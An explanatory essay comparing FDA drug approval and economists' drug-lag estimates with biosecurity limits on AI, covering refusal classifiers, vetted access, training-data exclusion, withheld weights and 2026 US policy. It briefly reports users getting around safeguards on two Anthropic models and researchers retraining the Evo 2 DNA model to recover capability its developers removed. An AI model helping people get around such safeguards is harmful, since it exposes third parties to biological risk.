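# How Drug Approval Differs from Biosecurity Restrictions on AI

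## What is drug lag, and why is it compared with biosecurity limits on AI?

Drug approval rules let a company sell a medicine only after a regulator, in the United States the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has judged the company's tests of its safety and efficacy. Drug lag is the delay or loss of useful medicines that such rules cause, and the resulting illness and death. Physicians and economists have argued about its size since the early 1970s. Critics of the FDA hold that a patient who dies waiting for a drug that already works is as much a victim as one poisoned by a bad drug, but that hardly anyone notices the first kind of death.

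Opponents of restrictions on AI now use the same reasoning, citing the FDA as evidence that caution causes deaths. The companies behind the leading AI systems limit what those systems will do in biology, because knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone who wants to start an outbreak. Whether the FDA argument applies to these limits depends on how drug approval works and what the AI restrictions are.

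### How a drug gets approved

Two disasters shaped the American system. In 1937 a Tennessee company mixed a sulfa drug (an early antibacterial) with the poison diethylene glycol and sold it as a syrup. More than 100 people died, many of them children. No law had required the company to test the product. Congress responded with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. A company could then sell the drug without explicit FDA approval if the agency raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

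The other disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe birth defects in roughly 10,000 children around the world. It never reached the American market, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data. In 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments, which changed the 1938 rule. Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" from well-controlled studies that a drug works, and they could no longer sell a drug simply because the FDA had not objected. Critics have complained ever since that the main new requirement concerned efficacy, although thalidomide was a safety problem and the 1938 rule had already kept it off the American market.

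A company today starts with laboratory and animal studies. It then tells the FDA that it plans to test the drug in people, and the agency has 30 days to block the trial. Phase 1 trials give the drug to about 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. Phase 2 trials enroll up to several hundred patients and look for signs that the drug works. In phase 3, researchers usually assign several hundred to several thousand patients at random to receive either the new drug or a comparison, such as a placebo or the existing treatment. The company sends all the results to the FDA, which aims to decide in about ten months, or six for drugs that look like a major advance. After approval, the agency keeps watching for side effects and can take the drug off the market.

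The burden of proof therefore falls on the maker. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, considers this one of the useful lessons of drug review for AI policy. Its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) contrasts this approach with one in which the public or an enforcement agency has to find harm after it has happened. The institute also likes that the FDA can accept different measures of success as proof for different diseases.

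### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator deciding whether to allow a drug can make a type 1 error, by allowing a harmful drug, or a type 2 error, by withholding a beneficial one. The names come from statistics, where a type 1 error means rejecting a true starting assumption. Here the starting assumption is that the drug is no good, and its maker has to overturn it.

| | The drug is safe and works | The drug is harmful or useless |
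|---|---|---|
| **The regulator allows it** | Correct: patients benefit | Type 1 error: patients suffer harm, or take something useless in place of a better treatment |
| **The regulator withholds it** | Type 2 error: patients go without a drug that would have helped | Correct: patients avoid the harm |

The strongest version of the drug lag argument is that requiring more evidence makes type 1 errors rarer but delays good drugs, and that this delay is itself a type 2 error. A drug that the FDA approves today would have worked just as well a year ago. If it prevents 5,000 deaths a year, two extra years of testing lead to 10,000 deaths that it could have prevented, even though the regulator makes the right decision in the end. Other drugs never reach the market because the trials would cost more than the maker expects to earn.

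Even honest and able officials will drift toward asking for too much evidence before approving a drug. If they approve a bad one, they will face injured patients, newspaper stories and perhaps a hearing in Congress. If they delay a good one, almost nobody will confront them, because the patients who died for lack of it can't be told apart from those who would have died anyway.

None of this calls for abolishing trials. The claim is that the bar stands higher than the one that would save the most lives, and a rough inequality makes it precise. Suppose the regulator can wait *T* years for a test that will settle whether a drug is good. Let *p* be the chance that the drug is bad, *H* the deaths a bad drug would cause before anybody withdrew it, and *N* the deaths per year that a good one would prevent. Waiting saves lives on average only if

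*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *N* × *T*

With *N* at 5,000, *T* at two years and *p* at one in ten, *H* would have to exceed 90,000. Few medicines have done that much harm, so a drug this promising should probably be released early. If the drug prevents only 50 deaths a year, the threshold falls to 900 and the case for waiting looks much stronger. These numbers are invented, and the inequality omits, among other things, injuries short of death and the value of what doctors learn from the trials. The argument relies heavily on the assumption that *H* has a limit. A drug mostly harms the people who take it, and the harm tails off once they stop.

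### What limits AI in biology

A biosecurity restriction on AI limits a system's release, training data, answers or users to prevent it from helping anyone cause biological harm. Such restrictions apply to general-purpose systems like Claude and ChatGPT and to specialized models that learn from DNA or protein sequences the way a chatbot learns from text. Five kinds of restriction were in use by late 2026.

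The most familiar biosecurity limit on AI is refusal, in which the system or a filter attached to it declines a request. When the AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added classifiers, which are separate AI models that scan questions and answers and block material that could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to need them, but said it could no longer rule that out. This is close to the FDA's starting assumption, except that Anthropic applied it to its own product.

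Verified access programs relax refusals for people whose identity and purpose the company has checked. OpenAI announced one for life-science research alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, offering less restricted versions to vetted institutions working in areas such as biodefense. Whether AI restrictions cause their own version of drug lag depends largely on whether such programs reach the researchers who need them.

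Developers can also leave dangerous data out of a model's training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the example of Evo 2, a DNA model from the nonprofit Arc Institute and its collaborators. The developers trained Evo 2 on about nine trillion DNA base pairs but left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans. This protection is partial, because other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses and recovered a modest ability of the kind the developers had tried to prevent.

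A fourth restriction is to withhold a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. If the weights are public, anyone can copy, run and alter the model, so filters and user checks become much less effective. In 2024 the company EvolutionaryScale published the weights of a small version of its protein model ESM3, after removing viruses and certain toxins from the training data. It kept the larger versions on its own servers. Companies also have commercial reasons to withhold weights, so it is hard to say how much of this withholding is a biosecurity measure.

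Government review before release is the newest of the five and so far the least focused on biology. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for national security risks, including biosecurity. In May 2026 it signed agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models the public had not yet seen, according to Fortune (2026). The companies take part by agreement, and the center has no power comparable to the FDA's to keep a product off the market.

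So developers set most of these limits and can loosen them, while law plays a smaller part. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including expert-level help with biological weapons, and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. The European Union's AI Act also requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Neither law sets up product-by-product approval like the FDA's.

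The restrictions on AI are also patchy. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey's researchers examined 57 leading tools closely, and 61.5% of those they classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. They found no correlation between how much a tool could help with misuse and how hard it was to get. A drug regulator with similar gaps would review some medicines carefully while others were available without review. These gaps somewhat weaken the case for the restrictions, since a determined person can use an unrestricted tool instead, but they also weaken the complaint that the restrictions are stifling biology.

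### The dispute over an "FDA for AI"

People were comparing AI rules with drug approval well before 2026. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. That year Markus Anderljung and colleagues noted, in a paper quoted by the AI Now Institute, that governments already require licenses in drug manufacturing, air travel and banking, and suggested requiring them for advanced AI too. R Street Institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an "FDA for Algorithms"* opposed pre-market approval, calling it a recipe for technological stagnation.

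The idea of approving AI models like drugs came back in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company at first declined to release it to the public. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said that the administration was studying an executive order under which future models with similar risks would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug." Bloomberg Law's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) shows that he was talking about threats to business and government computer networks, not pathogens.

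The technology industry and other parts of the White House pushed back against the remark, as CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* recounts. The remark also prompted the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, the fullest statement so far of the drug lag argument as applied to AI. The essay refers to the 2023 R Street article as earlier work by the same writers, and the AI Now Institute credits that article to Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two longtime opponents of licensing for new technology.

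Thierer and Chilson begin with beta blockers, a class of heart and blood pressure drugs. By their account, Europeans had already had propranolol for three years when the FDA cleared it in 1968, and American approval for high blood pressure and angina came only in 1978. They estimate that this and related delays led to thousands of deaths a year, a figure that needs separate examination. Their other examples are the AIDS activists' 1988 protest outside the FDA's headquarters, the agency's slow clearance of COVID-19 tests, and its long block on consumer genetic health reports. They argue that officials are blamed for a drug's side effects but not for the deaths of people who needed a delayed drug, which the essay calls the "invisible graveyard."

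This criticism is fair as history, though one-sided, but applying it to AI is shakier. Thierer and Chilson note that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to go from discovery to registration, and ask readers to imagine the same for AI models, which are often released and replaced within 10 to 15 months. But the drug figure covers all of discovery and development, of which the FDA's review is a small part, and nobody has proposed decade-long trials for chatbots. Their better argument is that a general-purpose model, unlike a drug, has countless uses, most of them harmless, so delaying one model delays everything people would have done with it. They add that approval favors large firms that can afford lawyers, and that requiring permission for a tool that produces speech may violate the First Amendment. They do accept voluntary testing, shared standards and early access for people who defend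 computer systems.

The order that followed was much milder than Hassett's remark. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, and the Federal Register published it as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It tells agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "other trusted partners." News reports often described this as 30 days before public release, but the public might wait longer. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify based on their ability to attack computer systems. The order does not mention biology. It also states that nothing in the section on the framework authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement."

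The closest equivalent to this arrangement in drug law is the 30-day wait before a company may begin human trials, which is stricter because it is compulsory and the FDA can halt the trial.

The system soon looked less voluntary in practice than in its text. On June 12 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, after a report that users had got around their safeguards. The order barred foreign access, but Anthropic had to take both models offline entirely for more than two weeks, according to *White House to host meeting on new AI review regime* (2026). On June 26 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. The administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has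 Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps amount to licensing without a statute.

On July 3, in the middle of this, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that there "will not be an FDA for AI." He said that an agency requiring "a team of lawyers before you can get a model out" would never happen under Trump, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026). OpenAI was then still waiting for the go-ahead on GPT-5.6. The administration has created no licensing agency, but it has shown that it can keep a model from the public when it wants to. For companies, that may be worse than an agency like the FDA, which publishes its standards and keeps to a timetable.

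Policy has moved since July, mostly toward self-regulation. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the administration finished its framework in early August, with tests aimed at hacking ability. The administration had not published the framework by October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered. In late September, six companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding," but nobody announced a way to enforce it, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). In October, Trump set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Deadlines followed in December, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI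 and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) agreeing to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by the end of January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

Almost all of this debate concerns AI as a whole, and it was driven by worry about hacking. Biology is a minor part of it. For instance, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* lists bioscience capability among the things that companies would probably choose to measure under self-regulation. Limits on what AI may do in biology are much narrower than an approval requirement for every new model. A filter that blocks certain questions about dangerous pathogens does not delay software for hospitals or fraud detection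 for banks, so Thierer and Chilson's warning about progress across the entire economy mostly does not apply to it. Their examples from medicine do apply, because faster drug discovery is one of the benefits they say an approval requirement would hold back, and a badly designed biology filter would hold it back too.

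## How was the cost of drug lag measured?

Much of the case against the FDA rests on a few studies from 1973 to 1985. Researchers could not identify the deaths caused by drug lag, so they used observable data such as the number of new drugs on sale, the dates when other countries approved them, and falling death rates from particular diseases.

### Peltzman's missing drugs

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, published the pioneering study in 1973. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs whose active ingredient nobody had marketed before, and estimated how many would have appeared without the 1962 amendments. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas explain in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* that he used data from 1948 to 1962 to estimate how the number of new drugs varied with demand, measured by such things as the number of prescriptions and spending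 on doctors. He then projected this relationship past 1962 and treated the gap between the projection and the actual number as the effect of the law. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) gives the projection as about 41 new drugs a year and the actual number as 16.

Congress had meant to keep ineffective drugs off the market, and a drop in new drugs would be no loss if the missing ones were ineffective. So Peltzman checked ratings by hospitals, state welfare panels and the American Medical Association, which suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective both before and after 1962. He also found that ineffective drugs had lost sales quickly even without the law. He concluded that the amendments had mostly blocked good drugs.

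Peltzman valued those drugs by their consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would pay and what they do pay. He estimated it from drug sales and subtracted the money that people no longer wasted on ineffective drugs. The remaining loss was about as large as a tax of 5 to 10 percent on all prescriptions.

The weakest step is attributing the entire gap to the law. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, points out that the decline began some months before the amendments took effect and that other countries had similar declines. Grabowski and his co-authors list other possible causes. Chemists may have already made the easier discoveries, and better toxicology had made safety testing more expensive. Thalidomide had also frightened doctors and companies. The economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate subcommittee that this fear alone would have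 cut the number of adventurous new drugs "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing."

Grabowski's team tried to separate these causes by comparing the United States with Britain, which had also experienced the thalidomide disaster and had access to the same science, but did not require formal proof of efficacy until 1971. They measured how many new drugs each country's companies discovered and introduced per dollar of research. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, that number fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They then assumed that without the 1962 law the American figure would have fallen at the British rate. On that assumption, regulation multiplied the research cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounts for more than a third of the total increase.

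So the law probably harmed drug research a good deal, but less than Peltzman thought. Grabowski and colleagues consider their figure conservative, because British companies also developed drugs for the American market and Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963. But they had British data for only two years before 1962, which is little evidence for a trend.

Sales are also a poor measure of health. Gieringer notes that worthless and even harmful patent medicines have often sold very well. A cheap drug that saves many lives could count for less in Peltzman's calculation than an expensive one that relieves a minor complaint.

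### Comparing America with Britain

The clinical researchers William Wardell and Louis Lasagna looked at specific drugs instead of totals. In *Regulation and Drug Development*, they compared the dates when new drugs went on sale in the United States and Britain in nine areas of medicine, up to the end of 1971. They added up the differences in "drug-years." One drug-year means that one drug was available in only one of the two countries for one year.

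| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| **Drugs sold in both countries: number that arrived here first** | 43, by 2.8 years on average | 25, by 2.4 years on average |
| **Drug-years of earlier availability** | 120 | 59 |
| **Drugs sold in only this country** | 77 | 21 |
| **Drug-years of exclusive availability** | 256 | 68 |

Another 14 drugs reached both countries in the same year.

Wardell and Lasagna also checked whether Britain's lead in approving drugs had caused more injuries. They found only a few drugs that Britain alone had approved and later withdrawn or restricted for safety reasons, and they judged the harm from these to be small. Most serious drug reactions came from old, familiar medicines. In one North American study of more than 6,000 hospital patients, treatment had caused 27 deaths, and only two of these involved new or recent drugs. Wardell and Lasagna concluded that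 the United States had lost more than it gained from its caution.

But a simple count treats all drugs as equally valuable. Guanoxan, one of the drugs available only in Britain, lowered blood pressure but often affected the liver. British doctors seem to have reserved it for the few patients whom nothing else helped. Judging from sales, patients spent less than 0.25% as many days on it as on the common alternative, methyldopa. Wardell and Lasagna reply that a drug with little value for the average patient can matter a great deal to a few. That is true, but it does not establish how many lives a drug-year is worth.

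FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt accepted that there was a lag but denied that American patients had suffered, according to Time's *The Drug Lag*. In his view, no other country had a major breakthrough that Americans had gone without.

Wardell and Lasagna's best estimate of the harm from drug lag came from nitrazepam, a sleeping pill that is much harder to overdose on than the barbiturates Americans were taking. They estimated that sedatives and sleeping pills caused at least 3,700 accidental deaths in the United States over the five years when Britain had approved a drug of this type and the United States had not. In New Zealand, where officials had encouraged the switch to nitrazepam, it made up about a third of sleeping pill use. They inferred that about a third of the American deaths, or roughly 1,200, were preventable. Later retellings gave a larger number. *Drug Lag*, an encyclopedia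 entry by *Wall Street Journal* editor Henninger, attributes to Wardell an estimate that more than 3,700 Americans may have died because of the delay. That is the total number of deaths, not the number that nitrazepam would have prevented.

### Beta blockers and 10,000 lives a year

The most famous estimate in the dispute is about beta blockers, the heart drugs with which Thierer and Chilson open their essay. In the 1979 article *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies*, Wardell estimated that one of them, practolol, would save at least 10,000 American lives a year if doctors used it optimally in heart attack patients. He did not show how he got this figure, and optimal use is hard to achieve. Practolol also had serious side effects, which came to light only after 250,000 patient-years of use in Britain. Gieringer counts about 1,000 British casualties. Wardell knew that the drug was toxic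 but thought its benefits far outweighed the harm.

Better evidence came in 1981, when researchers published a trial showing that another beta blocker, timolol, prevented deaths among people who had already had a heart attack. The FDA estimated that timolol could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year, so Wardell's guess was about the right size. The agency approved timolol for this use seven months after the study appeared. Gieringer calculated that 4,000 to 5,800 people died preventably in those months.

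Gieringer also gives a higher estimate of 45,000 to 70,000 deaths, which counts the full seven years from 1974, when there was already some clinical evidence that beta blockers prevent second heart attacks. This assumes that the FDA should have acted on the early evidence and that doctors would have adopted the treatment at once. But the trial that settled the question came only in 1981. He also concedes that doctors could legally prescribe propranolol, an older beta blocker sold in the United States since 1968, to heart attack patients. Few did so, because they didn't like to prescribe drugs for uses that the FDA had not approved.

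Thierer and Chilson's claim of thousands of deaths a year is therefore reasonable for the months after the timolol trial but much less certain for the years before. They also seem to have the wrong date for American approval of propranolol for angina, or heart pain. They put it in 1978, while Wardell and Lasagna, writing at the time, put it in 1973.

### Gieringer's rule

Gieringer, a policy consultant at Stanford, wanted to replace mandatory approval with warnings to patients. He tried to estimate the total harm from delay across all drugs. He used the usual drug lag calculation, which counts 1,000 lives lost for each year of delay to a drug that saves 1,000 lives a year.

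To apply it, he took official American death rates from 1950 to 1977 for 11 diseases, including high blood pressure, stroke, pneumonia and tuberculosis. With help from physicians and pharmacologists, he estimated how much of the fall in each was due to new drugs. He tried to exclude improvements that were already under way. Tuberculosis deaths, for instance, had been falling by more than 4% a year since the early 1900s, so he credited drugs with only about half of the decline after 1950. In total, he estimated that new drugs had reduced deaths by 50 to 102 per 100,000 people over the 27 years. Most of this reduction was in deaths from high blood pressure and stroke.

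Spread evenly, that improvement is about 1.9 to 3.8 fewer deaths per 100,000 each year. If every new drug had arrived a year late, each year's death rate would have been higher by that amount. In a population of 200 million, this means 3,700 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 37,000 to 76,000 per decade.

The last step is to multiply by the length of the delay. Reports from the early 1980s put the FDA's average approval time for important drugs at 8 to 19 months. An 8-month delay gives 21,000 deaths per decade, excluding tuberculosis, for which the main breakthrough came before 1950. A 19-month delay gives 120,000, including tuberculosis.

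Gieringer compared this with the casualties that strict regulation had prevented, counting both deaths and serious injuries. He listed the drug accidents since 1950 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people worldwide. Three were far larger than the rest, and all three happened mainly outside the United States: thalidomide, a concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere, and clioquinol, a diarrhea medicine that injured thousands of people in Japan. If the United States had suffered casualties at the same rate as other developed countries, it would have had about 1,000 more deaths and 8,000 more injuries over 30 years, or about 3,000 casualties per decade. Gieringer rounded this up generously to 5,000 per decade, with 10,000 as the worst case.

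His lowest estimate of lives lost is therefore about twice his highest estimate of casualties avoided. The comparison favors the FDA in one respect, because it counts only deaths as losses but counts both deaths and injuries as casualties avoided. It also leaves out the nonfatal strokes and other illnesses that earlier approval would have prevented, and the drugs that companies never developed.

However, other weaknesses may make the estimate too high. Gieringer admits that most of the fall in death rates came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were short. He combined the medical progress of one period with the approval times of another, so his result holds only if later drugs were as valuable as earlier ones. Patients also did not always benefit as soon as a drug was approved. Blood pressure drugs were on the market in the 1950s, but a survey in 1960–62 found that only 11.9% of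 people with high blood pressure had it under control. The share reached about 45% after a public education campaign in the 1970s. For drugs like these, approval a year earlier might have saved far fewer lives than the rule implies.

The casualty list is also incomplete, because it includes only accidents that happened somewhere. If a company abandoned a toxic drug because it would never have passed FDA review, the list omits the people this protected. They are as hard to identify as the patients who died waiting for a drug. Gieringer acknowledges that it is generally impossible to know how many more casualties there would have been without regulation. His numbers make it likely that delay caused more deaths than it prevented, but they are too rough to show by how much.

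### Faster review after 1992

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA collect fees from drug companies in return for meeting performance goals in its reviews. This made it possible to study the effect of speed by looking at a change within one country. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005), in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 life-years, while at most about 56,000 life-years were lost. (A life-year is one additional year of life for one person.)

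The team made its estimate of losses deliberately pessimistic. They blamed the law for every new drug that the FDA approved after 1992 and that later left the market for safety reasons, and they assumed that these drugs had helped nobody. Their explanation appears in *Quotations*, a collection of economists' views on an advocacy website critical of the FDA.

The estimate of life-years gained is less solid than it looks because it was converted from a sum of money. Philipson's team calculated that the law had produced $18 billion to $31 billion in benefits, which equals 180,000 to 310,000 life-years at $100,000 each. But $11 billion to $13 billion of that went to drug companies. Consumers alone gained $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate, and the bottom of that range is slightly below the worst-case loss. The law probably still did more good than harm,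 since the worst case is so extreme, but the margin is narrower than it is with the companies' gains included. The law also sped up the FDA's reviews without changing the proof-of-efficacy rule, so it is better evidence against slow reviews than against demanding trials.

Casey Mulligan, another Chicago economist, updated Peltzman's argument with two cases. One is generic drugs. These are copies of medicines that have already passed review, so delaying them does little to protect patients from useless products. The FDA approved an average of 54 generics a month in the two years before May 2017 and 73 a month in the two years after. Drug prices fell relative to other prices. Mulligan estimates that easier entry for generics since 2012 has produced a net gain worth about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. By comparison, Peltzman estimated a loss of about 8% of industry revenue.

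His other case is COVID-19 vaccines. He assumes that COVID-19 would kill 500,000 Americans a year without a vaccine, and that a vaccine would prevent 90% of those deaths. He values each death at $2.1 million, a low figure that reflects the age and poor health of many victims. On these assumptions, a six-month delay costs about $470 billion. Including the work, schooling and other activity that people gave up to avoid infection raises the cost to between $680 billion and $2.05 trillion. He adds that rare, enormous events may make up much of the total cost of delay (a "fat tail"), since very dangerous pandemics happen only once or twice a century.

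These figures are the cost of a six-month delay, but Mulligan did not estimate how many months the FDA actually added. Moderna settled on its vaccine's genetic sequence in January 2020 and the FDA authorized the vaccine that December, but the company also needed that time to run trials and build up production. Still, each month of delay is extremely expensive when the disease is spreading and the vaccine works.

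### Who did the measuring

Most of these researchers wanted looser rules. Wardell was affiliated with the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that published his book with Lasagna. The libertarian Cato Institute published Gieringer's article, and Philipson later worked on deregulation in the Trump White House. Peltzman wrote in 2005 that the efficacy requirement had been a "public health disaster." *Quotations* lists 35 economists who favor loosening the approval rules and finds only three exceptions. That suggests broad agreement among economists who write about the subject, but the site's editors collected quotations and did not survey economists.

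People who already opposed the rules chose many of the assumptions behind these estimates, and few researchers with the opposite view have tried to produce a competing total. This doesn't make the numbers wrong. Gieringer, for example, set out the main objections to Peltzman's study and the weak points in his own.

### Does the United States still lag?

The American lag lasted through the 1980s. *The drug lag*, an update covering 1977 to 1987, found that the average lag behind Britain was 1.9 years in both halves of the decade. Henninger cites a Tufts University study of 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 1985 and 1986. Of these, 72% had already been available abroad, for an average of 5.5 years.

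Today the United States usually gets new drugs at least as early as any other country. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025. According to OncoDaily's *FDA CDER Releases 15th Annual New Drug Therapy Approvals Report for 2025*, 70% of them won approval in the United States before any other country. An FDA official put the share at about half in a talk reported in RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025*. Japan's regulator was faster than the FDA in 2024, with the shortest review times of six agencies, according to RAPS's *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times*. But differences in approval dates between countries now come mostly from when companies apply, rather than from how long regulators take.

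The original complaint, that Americans wait for drugs Europeans already have, is therefore largely out of date. The remaining concerns are harder to measure. Trials may take too long everywhere, and companies may drop promising drugs because trials cost too much.

### What made the estimates possible

Researchers used four things to put numbers on drug lag, and anyone who wants a similar number for AI restrictions will need them or some substitute. The first was a known benefit per patient. The timolol trial measured how much the drug reduced deaths, and Gieringer's rule depends on such a result for its starting figure of 1,000 lives. The second was a country that already had the drug, which showed that earlier approval was possible and how long Americans had waited. The third was a group of patients they could count, such as heart attack survivors or the people whose deaths appear in national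 statistics. Finally, they needed records of both the harm from drugs that other countries approved early and the deaths from waiting, so that they could compare the two.

The estimates are less reliable when any of these is missing. Peltzman's calculation implies about 25 missing drugs a year, but as Mulligan notes, it is hard to know which diseases those drugs would have treated. Peltzman therefore had to value them by sales.

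## Who bears the risk, and who has agreed to it?

Estimates of drug lag count deaths whether or not the people at risk had accepted the danger. Many critics of the FDA think consent should be considered first. They see no good reason for an official to forbid a drug that endangers only the person who takes it, if that person understands the danger. This is a strong argument for most medicines, but it doesn't extend to pathogens, which can infect people who never accepted the risk.

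### Warnings instead of approval

Gieringer called his alternative to mandatory approval "informed choice." He argued that no drug is "safe and effective" for everyone, because that depends on a patient's age, genes and other illnesses, and on how much risk the patient will accept. His example was Oraflex, an arthritis drug that the FDA approved by a fast route. It left the market after poisoning 61 people in Britain and 11 in the United States, yet some patients said that nothing else had helped them as much. A single national decision was bound to fail either the patients Oraflex harmed or those it helped.

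Under informed choice, companies could sell an unapproved drug with the label "NOT FDA APPROVED." The FDA would grade the evidence for unproven drugs, and health officials would watch more closely for side effects once drugs were on sale. Patients would get written warnings with every prescription and would sign a statement before taking the riskiest drugs. Anyone who trusted the FDA could go on taking only approved medicines. Gieringer pointed out that British doctors were already giving thalidomide to women with Behçet's syndrome, a rare inflammatory disease, after the women signed a statement saying that they knew the dangers and did not intend to become pregnant.

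He thought warnings would have prevented most drug disasters about as well as approval did, since many of the disasters involved heavy doses or long use. This is plausible but weakly supported, and he acknowledged that researchers had done little work on how patients respond to warnings.

### Flanigan's case for pharmaceutical freedom

Gieringer argued mainly from results, while the philosopher Jessica Flanigan argues from rights in her book *Pharmaceutical Freedom* and in a Cato Unbound debate, *About this Issue*. Doctors may not treat a competent adult who refuses, even if refusing is dangerous. Flanigan thinks the reasons for that rule also give patients a right to take drugs that a doctor or regulator advises against.

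Roberts (2020), in *How to Regulate the Right to Self-Medicate*, retells Flanigan's main example. Frida and Karl both have diabetes. Frida's doctor recommends insulin, but she prefers to rely on diet and exercise, and the law lets her refuse. Karl's doctor recommends diet and exercise. Karl knows he won't keep it up and wants insulin, but he can't get a prescription. Both are making a decision about their own bodies, and both know better than their doctors how they want to live. Flanigan sees no moral difference that would justify respecting only Frida's choice.

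She would therefore end prescription requirements and compulsory testing before sale. The FDA could still test and certify drugs, but it could not stop anyone from buying an uncertified one. She concedes that some people would make bad choices, but argues that patients can agree to the dangers of a drug, whereas "no one consents to the dangers of drug regulation."

Two bioethicists in the Cato debate, Craig Klugman and Alison Bateman-House, doubt that the choices would be informed. Klugman expects companies to stop running large, expensive trials if the law no longer required them, and without those trials nobody would know the risks. Roberts, who sympathizes with Flanigan, finds a related weakness in her argument. Flanigan holds that a manufacturer must disclose known risks because hiding them deceives the buyer. But a company that openly announces it is withholding information deceives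 nobody, so the duty to disclose could disappear.

American law has adopted a small part of this position. Right to Try laws, which Congress extended nationwide in 2018, let people with life-threatening illnesses seek drugs that have passed early safety tests but lack full approval. Christina Sandefur of the Goldwater Institute, which designed the state laws, said at the Cato debate that a Texas doctor had treated some 100 cancer patients this way and that many had outlived their prognosis. Without a comparison group, this is weak evidence that the drug worked. But the consent argument is attractive in such cases because the patients had little to lose and bore the risk themselves.

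### When the risk falls on someone else

A little algebra shows what the consent argument leaves out. Let *b* be what the user of a product expects to gain and *r* the harm the user risks. Let *B* be the expected gain to everyone else and *e* the expected harm to everyone else. A user who thinks only of himself or herself goes ahead if

*b* > *r*

A decision that counts everyone goes ahead if

*b* + *B* > *r* + *e*

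For most medicines, *B* and *e* are small, so the two tests usually agree and little goes wrong when patients decide for themselves. When someone asks an AI system for help with biology, *r* is usually close to zero, because reading an answer is not dangerous. But *B* and *e* may both be large, because the answer might contribute to a vaccine or to an outbreak. The user's consent covers only *r*, which is a negligible part of what is at stake.

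Gieringer's warning labels fail for the same reason. A label helps by warning people of a danger to themselves. A warning on an AI system's answer would reach the user, who is in little danger, but not the people an attacker might infect.

Flanigan's principles do not protect the attacker either. She accepts quarantine when it is necessary and no milder measure would work, because infecting other people violates their rights over their bodies. For the same reason, she accepts limits on antibiotics and, in some cases, compulsory vaccination. A supporter of pharmaceutical freedom can therefore support biosecurity restrictions on AI without contradiction.

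But Flanigan's principles don't justify every restriction. She defends speed limits and pollution laws because they forbid activities with a high risk of harming others, and a single question about a virus almost never carries a high risk. Yet she also accepts limits on antibiotics, even though one course adds very little to resistance. AI restrictions are harder to justify as necessary while attackers can turn to unrestricted tools.

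She also opposes bans on advertising prescription drugs to patients, which she considers censorship of speech about a lawful activity. An AI system's answer is more like speech than a drug. Starting an epidemic is illegal, but a filter often can't tell a criminal's question from a researcher's.

### Drugs that harm people who never took them

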